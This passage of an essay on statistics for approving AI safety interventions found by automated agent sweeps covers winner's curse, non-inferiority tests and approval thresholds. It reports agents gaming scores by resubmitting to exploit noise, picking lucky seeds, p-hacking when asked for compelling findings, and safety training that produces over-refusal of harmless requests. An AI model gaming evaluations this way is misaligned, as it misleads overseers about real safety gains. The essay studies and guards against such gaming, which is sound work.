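Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores (the winner's curse). The researchers picked a method for its score on the unseen benchmark, so that score is also biased upwards, though by less, and only the method's Petri result is free of this bias.

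Some agents deliberately exploited the scoring noise by resubmitting, which accounted for 26 of the 39 flagged attempts at cheating. One agent accurately described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". With quality fixed, the best of five submissions beats the average by about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

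### What the winners achieved

The winners closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success) of the gap. The top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect there, all ten would win by chance about once in a thousand times. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models on almost every failure, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

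The researchers also tried a model close to production. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint (a saved, partly trained version) of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released model closed 72%.

In this trial, the agent was optimising its score on Petri, a test left untouched in the main experiments. The 65% is the highest of dozens of noisy scores, so it is biased upward. Nobody picked the released model for its score in this audit, so its 72% doesn't have that bias, and the true difference is probably more than 7 points.

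### What each criterion would ask of one winner

The deception winner is a useful case because Chen and colleagues report its audit results in detail. It was the best of 163 methods and closed 82% of the gap. In three-turn audits, the average dishonesty rating fell from 7.5 to about 5.7 (95% interval ±0.6). If the 7.5 is equally precise, the improvement is about 4.2 standard errors, for a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.00001.

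To control the FWER, a lab that audits only this winner needs a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the lab plans to deploy whichever of the ten winners pass, it needs 0.005 or less for each. The deception winner would pass even at 0.0003, the threshold the lab would need if it had audited all 163 methods.

The FDR is the same as the FWER if the lab considers this winner alone. If the lab treats the ten winners as a batch and runs Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, the p-value threshold is between 0.01 and 0.10, depending on how many pass. The deception winner passes easily too.

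Calculating a sign error rate requires a prior. If true effects on the audit scale have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a point, the chance that this winner makes deception worse is less than 0.1%. But the lab has to repeat the calculation for everything else the method might damage. The winner also lost between 9.5 and 12 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. The test used 200 prompts, so the standard error of the difference is at most 5 points. If every effect size were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the method really harmed instruction-following would be at least 97%.

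To minimise expected loss, the lab must put the two effects on one scale. If the estimates are accurate, deployment is worthwhile when a one-point improvement in the audit is worth more than 5 to 6.5 points of instruction-following. A lab might accept that tradeoff for a chatbot but not for an agent that must follow precise specifications.

The lab may not have to accept the trade. Chen and colleagues also audited three lower-ranked deception methods, and the one in the middle of the ranking had a rating of 5.4, as good as the winner's. For prompt injection, the untrained model's rating was 8.7, the middle method's was 2.5 and the winner's was 2.1. If this pattern is general, a lab could choose the method in the upper half of the ranking that does the least damage elsewhere, and give up very little safety. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only four methods for each of two failures.

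The lowest-ranked deception method illustrates the risk of adopting an intervention whenever its estimated benefit is positive. It raised the score on every benchmark and passed the capability check, but its audit rating was 8.1, significantly worse than the untrained model's 7.5.

### A check that misses large drops

The capability check used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and the 200 IFEval prompts. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on any of these sets lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a method could pass with any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points.

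Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The reward hacking winner's maths score fell by 10 points. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that the fixes had worked "without degrading capabilities", but Chen and colleagues write in their appendix that the capability check rules out a collapse and doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

I think the evidence of harm to instruction-following is fairly strong. If none of the methods affected it, all ten scores would fall together only about once in a thousand times. The individual drops are also less ambiguous than the check implies, because two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. A one-sided 5% test of the difference would flag any drop above about 8 points, including the five largest. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would flag drops above about 6 points.

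The measured drops may even understate the true drops in capability. A method whose true drop is near the limit passes only if chance error leaves its measured drop within the limit, so the methods that pass will tend to look less harmful than they are.

Noisier measurement makes it harder for an intervention to pass a test of whether it works, but easier for it to pass a check for significant harm. With 50 prompts instead of 200, the capability check would have missed drops of up to 22 to 26 points.

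The opposite problem arose in two week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, where agents tried to improve ten safety ratings at once. The researchers added checks for incoherent answers, signs that the model recognised it was being audited, a drop in any of the ten ratings, and refusals of harmless requests. The refusal check decided the result. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best version that passed every check scored 21.6.

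That version only just passed. Its refusal rating was 1.047 on the 10-point scale, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, which is significant by an ordinary test, but an increase of 0.036 hardly matters. A test for any harm at all can therefore reject an intervention over a trivial change when measurements are precise, and miss a serious change when they are noisy.

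### Stating a margin and testing against it

A non-inferiority test avoids both problems. The lab first states a margin ε, the largest loss it is willing to accept on a guardrail. The null hypothesis is that the true loss is at least ε, so the lab assumes the intervention is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. It approves the intervention if

estimated change − 1.645 × standard error ≥ −ε.

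A check for detected harm has a plus sign in place of the minus:

estimated change + 1.645 × standard error ≥ −ε.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) show how much the sign matters. Suppose an update lowers a score by 20 points, the lab can tolerate a drop of 5, and the standard error is 10. The check for detected harm approves the update 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the non-inferiority test.

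The drawback is that harmless interventions often fail too. Suppose a lab allows a loss of 5 points on 200 instruction-following prompts, with the standard error of 3.5 points used earlier for paired scores. An intervention then passes only if the measured score rises by about 0.8 points, so one that has no real effect on the score passes only 41% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 620 prompts, or about 3,900 if the allowed loss is 2 points.

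A failed test is therefore not evidence of harm. *Stateful CARS* (2026) describes an evaluation of AI agents on 15 tasks with a margin of 0.10, in which four of six variants failed only because their intervals were wider than the margin. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the incumbent in every run, also because there was too little data. A lab whose method fails for this reason should collect more data before rejecting it.

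The margin should depend on what a loss would do to users. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points for comparisons of accuracy, but recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. The lab also has to choose the margin before it sees the results because, as *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) explains, choosing it afterwards would determine the outcome. A team that wants to deploy after seeing a drop of 9.5 points could always find reasons to tolerate 15 or 20.

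Non-inferiority is also the natural test when a candidate has an advantage that its score doesn't reflect. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives lower cost and simpler implementation as examples. Anthropic estimates that the solution found for the Opus 4.8 checkpoint was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, so a lab might accept a slightly lower safety score. But the solution scored 7 points below the released model, so it could pass only if the lab tolerated a loss of well over 7 points.

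### Why passing every check needs no correction

A lab that approves an intervention only when it passes every guardrail test doesn't need a stricter threshold for each test, as it would in a sweep with many candidates. Similarly, a lab needs no correction if it names five interventions in advance and makes its claim only if all five pass. An intervention that does unacceptable harm to instruction-following can be approved only if it passes the instruction-following test by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding a maths or refusal test can only lower the chance of approval, however the tests are correlated.

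Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and it can include the safety benchmark as well. Suppose the lab deploys a winner only when a 5% test shows a safety gain and a 5% non-inferiority test passes on every guardrail. A given winner that has no benefit or does unacceptable harm then has at most a 5% chance of being deployed.

Correcting for the number of guardrails can make a check for detected harm more likely to miss harm, because the correction makes the threshold for declaring harm stricter. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update whose loss was just beyond the tolerance on one measure. With a single measure, the update passed the check for detected harm 93% of the time. With 32 measures and a Bonferroni correction, it passed 99.7% of the time. It passed the uncorrected non-inferiority tests between 2.6% and 2.9% of the time.

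Adding guardrails does reduce the lab's overall power, because a harmless change has to pass all of them. To compensate, the streaming company Spotify raises the power of each guardrail test and leaves its significance level unchanged (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*). If three independent guardrails each pass a harmless change 80% of the time, all three pass it only 51% of the time. To get back to 80%, the lab can divide the 20% chance of failure among the three, which means a power of about 93% for each. With a 5-point margin, that takes about 990 prompts per guardrail instead of 620.

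The number of candidates still matters. If a lab runs the guardrails on many harmful candidates and deploys any that passes, one will eventually pass by luck. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, this happened 97.5% of the time with 100 slightly harmful candidates. Dividing the error budget by 100 reduced that rate to 3%. The lab can avoid this correction by picking one winner first and then running the guardrails once on fresh questions.

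Chen and colleagues reused the same 700 capability questions for every method. That is reasonable for discarding bad candidates during a search, but a lab would need a new test before deployment.

### What a useless safeguard costs

In the sweep of 150, a null candidate does nothing, so a lab with no adoption costs minimises expected loss by adopting every candidate. These conditions rarely hold for a deployed safeguard.

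The most serious harm is false assurance. Suppose a lab believes that a new filter stops half of all attacks, so it gives twice as many people access to the model. If the filter does nothing, the number of successful attacks doubles because the lab relied on it. Bowkis and colleagues raise a related worry in a summary published by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. They warn that even correct research results could be combined into an overconfident assessment of safety.

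A useless safeguard can also reduce capability. Training a model to refuse more often easily raises its safety score, but users then lose help with harmless requests. When agents worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, the methods that failed the refusal check closed 80% of the gap on average, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the worst case on such benchmarks, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless prompts. Almost none of the winners' gains carried over to other jailbreak benchmarks, so a lab that deployed a winner could have given up helpfulness for very little safety.

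Finally, a useless safeguard may replace a better one. If a stage of training can use only one method, adopting a useless one for prompt injection would mean losing the 6.6-point improvement that the winner achieved in the audit.

These harms justify asymmetric regret better than a general feeling that safety work should be cautious. In the main sweep, if a useless safeguard does as much harm as a working one does good, the lab should adopt about 12 of the 150 candidates instead of all of them.

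### A winner that didn't transfer

An earlier Anthropic study shows why a lab should test the model it means to deploy. In the weak-to-strong experiments, nine agents spent five days looking for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Wen and colleagues report that the best method recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for the best of four existing methods that two researchers had tuned for a week. The agents could submit without limit, and some picked the luckiest random seed and built on it, so the 97% probably overstates what a fresh run would recover.

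In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers then tried two methods on other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in maths but made the coding results worse. An intervention can thus help on one task and do harm on another, even when the agents' search gave no sign of the harm.

The method the researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, gave the half-point gain already mentioned, which was not statistically significant. None of the error rates would support deploying it on that evidence. Minimizing expected loss might support deployment if adoption took no resources and a useless method did no damage, but neither is likely in production.

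The result doesn't show that the method is useless either. The researchers tried one idea with a simple way of scoring answers, and they suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge. A lab that still sees promise in the method should improve the implementation and test it again.

In the Opus 4.8 trial, the agent searched for solutions on the same model that the researchers wanted to fix, so the solutions didn't have to transfer to another model. But the agent also optimised against the audit. Before deploying a winner from such a search, a lab would need to run a second audit that the agent had never optimised against, and guardrail tests large enough to rule out the losses it can't accept.

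## Publishing and approving results when experiments are cheap

A lab can withdraw an intervention it regrets deploying, but once it publishes the intervention, people elsewhere decide whether to use it. They have different beliefs and different stakes, and they know less about the sweep.

Two people with different priors or adoption costs can reasonably make different decisions about the same result, as the six-point candidate showed. A single verdict from the lab therefore can't serve every reader, but each reader can do the calculation themselves if the lab publishes the estimate and its standard error.

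The lab can also use its other 149 results to estimate how large true effects tend to be. Readers who see only the winner have to guess, and they will guess too high if the literature contains only winners.

Checking a result is more valuable when many readers may adopt it, because if it is wrong, they all make the same mistake and their errors don't average out. In the earlier example, repeating the benchmark for the six-point candidate was worth 0.07 points to one lab. For a hundred labs in the same position, it is worth 7 points in total, and only one of them has to run the repeat.

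### A rule that also decides who experiments

When one party judges another's results, the threshold affects which experiments people run. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) describes a buyer who wants evidence that a technology works and a developer who knows more about it than the buyer does. The rule the buyer uses to evaluate the data also affects whether the developer thinks an experiment is worth running.

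Viviano and colleagues base their case for multiple testing corrections on this second effect. An approver, such as a drug regulator, announces a p-value threshold t. A researcher then decides whether to pay C for a study of m interventions, and earns b for each one that passes. If every intervention has a true effect of exactly zero, each passes with probability t, so

expected profit = b × m × t − C.

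The approver wants researchers with nothing useful to stay away, which requires this profit to be zero or less. But a threshold stricter than necessary would also discourage researchers whose interventions do help. The best threshold is therefore the highest one that removes the profit:

t = C/(b × m).

A researcher could still mix useful interventions with harmful ones. Viviano and colleagues prove that, at this threshold, the expected effect on welfare is never negative if the interventions' effects are additive and the estimates are equally precise.

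If a study costs the same however many interventions it tests, C is fixed and the formula is the Bonferroni correction with C/b in place of α. If each test adds the same cost c and there are no other costs, then C = c × m and the threshold is c/b for any number of tests. Running more tests gives researchers more chances of a lucky result, but each test also adds c to the cost of the study.

Holm's procedure is not optimal here, because the adoptions it makes beyond Bonferroni's would give a researcher with nothing useful a small expected profit.

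If the researcher needs only one success, for example because a paper needs one significant finding, the approver instead has to limit the chance of at least one false finding when none of the interventions work. This is called weak control of the family-wise error rate (FWER). The same holds if the researcher may report only one winner.

### Drug trials and development programmes

Real costs lie between the two extremes. Viviano and colleagues used published data on drug trials, in which fixed costs made up 46% of the average cost of a late-stage trial. For programme evaluation, they used about 700 funding proposals submitted to J-PAL, a network that runs experiments on anti-poverty programmes. Doubling the number of programmes in an experiment raised its total cost by only about 10 to 17%. The table shows the resulting thresholds if 5% is the right threshold for a single test.

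| Number of tests | Drug trials | Programme evaluation | Šidák |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 1.4% | 0 | 0 |

Drug trials need some correction for multiple testing, but much less than Šidák's. Programme evaluations need nearly the full Šidák correction, because including an extra programme adds little to the cost.

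The threshold also rises with sample size, because larger studies cost the researcher more. With a starting level of 2.5% and two tests, the threshold is 1.2% for a drug trial half the usual size and 2.3% for one twice the usual size.

In the model, tests belong to the same family when they share costs. Ten papers based on one sweep would form one family, because the researchers paid to set up the sweep only once. A team could get a looser threshold by presenting the papers as ten separate studies, and Viviano and colleagues warn of this kind of gaming.

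### The threshold for an automated sweep

The following example applies the formula to automated sweeps, which is an inference from the model, and its prices are invented. Suppose an outside team proposes interventions to a lab and earns $10,000 for each one the lab approves. The team pays $490 to set up a sweep and another $10 for each candidate.

| Candidates | Cost of the sweep | Threshold from the formula | Bonferroni at 5% |
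|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | $590 | 0.59% | 0.5% |
| 150 | $1,990 | 0.13% | 0.033% |
| 1,601 | $16,500 | 0.10% | 0.003% |

With an unadjusted 5% threshold, a team with 150 useless candidates would expect to get 7.5 approvals and earn $75,000 from a sweep that cost $1,990. With a 0.13% threshold, it would only break even.

Beyond 150 candidates the threshold hardly changes, because most of the cost is proportional to the number of tests. It settles at 0.1%, which is the $10 cost per test divided by the $10,000 reward. A 5% threshold would be right only if each test cost the team $500, so making no correction for the number of tests doesn't mean using 5%. When a test costs almost nothing compared with the reward, the threshold has to be strict even for a team that runs few tests.

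Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents analyse existing scientific datasets at an even lower price. Each analysis cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes. At that price, the threshold would settle at 0.017%, about half the Bonferroni threshold for 150 tests.

Cheap experiments also make a strict threshold easier to meet, because each candidate can be tested on more questions. In the main sweep, about 4.5 of the 15 working candidates would pass a threshold of 0.13%. With roughly 500 questions per candidate instead of 200, a working candidate would pass even a 0.1% threshold 80% of the time.

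The lab could instead charge the team $490 for each candidate it submits. A 5% threshold would then deter a team with nothing useful, but 36% of approvals in the main sweep would still be false.

### What a researcher's spending reveals

To limit that share, an approver can use the fact that researchers tend to pay for experiments they expect to succeed. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, consider a researcher who pays C for one trial and earns R if it leads to approval. The researcher runs the trial only if the chance of approval is at least C/R. The chance that the intervention is null and also passes is at most the threshold t. Dividing the second by the first gives

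P(null, given approval) ≤ t × R/C.

An approver who wants at most a quarter of approvals to be null can therefore set t at C/(4R) without a prior of its own. The researcher's prior doesn't have to be right either. Bates and colleagues prove that if a group of researchers makes money overall, the same bound applies to the ratio of the group's expected false approvals to its expected approvals.

They applied this to American drug approvals, assuming a trial cost of $50 million. If approval requires two significant trials, a useless drug passes about 0.06% of the time. At most 1.25% of approved drugs are then useless if each would earn $1 billion, and at most 12.5% if each would earn $10 billion. For a $100 billion drug there is no useful bound, because a company could expect to profit from testing a drug it knew to be useless.

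The bound is much less informative when experiments are cheap, because someone who spends $10 on a test reveals very little about whether they expect it to succeed. The lab then has to rely almost entirely on the data. Suppose the lab wants at most 25% of approvals to be null. If a team pays $10 per candidate, ignoring the set-up cost, the lab needs a threshold of 0.025%. In the main sweep, this would pass only 2.4 of the 15 working candidates, and about 1% of approvals would be null, far below the 25% limit. With the $490 fee, the threshold rises to 1.25%, which would pass about nine working candidates, and 16% of approvals would be null.

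An approver may also care about good interventions that it rejects or that nobody submits. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) look for the threshold that best balances false approvals against false rejections, taking into account how the threshold affects who applies.

### Agents that choose the test after seeing the data

Viviano and colleagues assume that the researcher names every test in advance, but agents often look at the data and try several analyses before settling on one.

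In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't help because they had chosen the family of tests after seeing the data. At the prices above, a team using such an agent could spend $500 studying an intervention with no effect and expect to earn at least $5,400.

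The researchers' remedy relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They rerun it on many subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. Let λ be how often it does so when that analysis looks at least as favourable as it first did, divided by how often it does so overall. By Bayes' rule,

corrected p-value = λ × reported p-value.

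If an agent is 2.4 times as likely to choose an analysis when the result looks good, correcting for this raises a p-value of 0.03 to 0.07. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. However, it requires many extra agent runs and doesn't account for people who change their instructions after seeing a result.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes users who asked an agent to find any seven-day period with a significant effect, or a reason to drop an inconvenient date. They sometimes succeeded, and the company now audits completed sessions for such requests.

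Agents told to favour a hypothesis can change their verdicts without changing their estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to favour the defensible analysis that best matched a hypothesis. One agent changed only its verdicts. The other more often counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two estimates was significant, in 5 of 20 runs compared with 1 of 20 before. A lab should therefore fix both the measurement and the rule for declaring success in advance.

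Registering a plan in advance protects less than it used to, because a researcher can try many versions of the plan with little effort and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis before the model it will be run on exists. A safety lab could register its method before anyone writes the final test questions.

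### Repeating an experiment until it works

*Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025) points out that the approval models also assume honest reporting. A researcher who hides failed attempts can get a favorable result by repeating an ordinary analysis, without having to choose an unusual one.

McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, model a researcher who repeats an experiment until it is significant or a deadline ends the work. Let γ be the chance of finishing each attempt in time. To keep the rate of false findings at α, the threshold has to be

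α(1 − γ)/(1 − αγ).

In data on social and medical studies, γ is roughly 0.8. At that value, an ordinary 5% test gives a false finding about 21% of the time, so the threshold has to fall to about 1%. If agents raise γ to 0.99, the 5% test gives a false finding 84% of the time and the threshold has to be 0.05%. As γ approaches 1, the required threshold falls towards zero. McCloskey and Michaillat conclude that standards should rise whenever technology makes experiments easier to repeat.

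Asking for more supporting results doesn't solve the problem if the researcher picks them. *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* (Sekeres) compares checks chosen by the author with checks chosen at random by an editor. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and each independent check succeeds 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. If three randomly chosen checks all succeed, the probability that the claim is true rises to 99.8%. If the author instead runs 150 checks and submits three successes, the probability stays at about 10%, because even a false claim would produce at least three successes 98% of the time.

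A journal or regulator could therefore require a list of reasonable checks before the results exist, then pick some at random to run. For an intervention against deception, the list might include several judge models, sets of questions and training seeds. This fails if the author can influence the list after learning which checks will succeed.

Reading the final report more carefully is a weak substitute. Miao and colleagues gave agents the same data but opposing beliefs about a question, and the agents reached opposing conclusions. Of 160 reports, 86% passed a review by another AI model. Human experts also reviewed a sample of 40 and passed 78% by majority vote. Each analysis was defensible, so the reviewers couldn't tell that the agent had selected it.

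### When the researcher works for the approver

The incentive model applies most clearly to outside suppliers, or to a company that wants a regulator's approval. If a safety team and its lab want the same thing, the team gains nothing from a false adoption, so the lab can choose the threshold that minimises expected loss and has no reason to set one as a deterrent.

Even inside a lab, an agent whose goal is a high score may have different interests from the lab's, as the repeated submissions in the Anthropic experiments suggest. Because the lab pays for the computing, C in the formula is zero for the agent. The threshold is then also zero, so no usable threshold would deter the agent from submitting useless candidates. A lab has to control such an agent in other ways, for example by limiting submissions or testing the winning candidate on data the agent can't reach.

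### What to report

A publication that lists interventions should give the number of candidates tested, including failures and repeated submissions, and the rule for choosing among them. It should also give every candidate's estimate and standard error so that readers can apply their own priors and losses.

A false discovery rate for the whole list isn't enough, because few readers will adopt every candidate on it, and the weakest candidates are much more likely to be null than the average one. Researchers should therefore report the local false discovery rate or local false sign rate of each candidate, along with the prior they used. If they expect readers to choose freely from the list and treat each candidate as established, they have good reason to control the family-wise error rate (FWER).

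The report should also state the cost of one more attempt. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a regulator could ask companies to declare fixed and variable costs when they register a trial. If researchers declared the same costs for a sweep, readers could judge how easily they could have run more attempts.

When a search selects a single intervention, the most important number is that intervention's effect on data the search didn't use. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) pairs a log of everything the agents tried with a test on data held back until the search had ended. The Petri audits in Chen and colleagues' main experiments served the same purpose. If fresh data aren't available, the authors should report an interval that accounts for the selection.

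Journal editors may worry that demanding a fresh test will discourage research. In Jagadeesan and Viviano's model, this concern can justify accepting results that researchers could have manipulated, but only when rigorous experiments are expensive for the researchers. Retesting one winner takes few resources compared with the sweep that found it, so the concern matters little here.

Researchers who run a fresh test must still choose how to score the winner, including which judge model to use. Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis would support a claim at least as extreme. They estimate it by having agents carry out many such analyses. In a study where human teams analysed the same immigration data, 13.5% of the reported results had an m-value below 0.05. A low m-value means that the result depends on unusual choices, though the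 claim may still be true. Even a result with a high m-value may be due to chance, because every analysis may use the same lucky training run.
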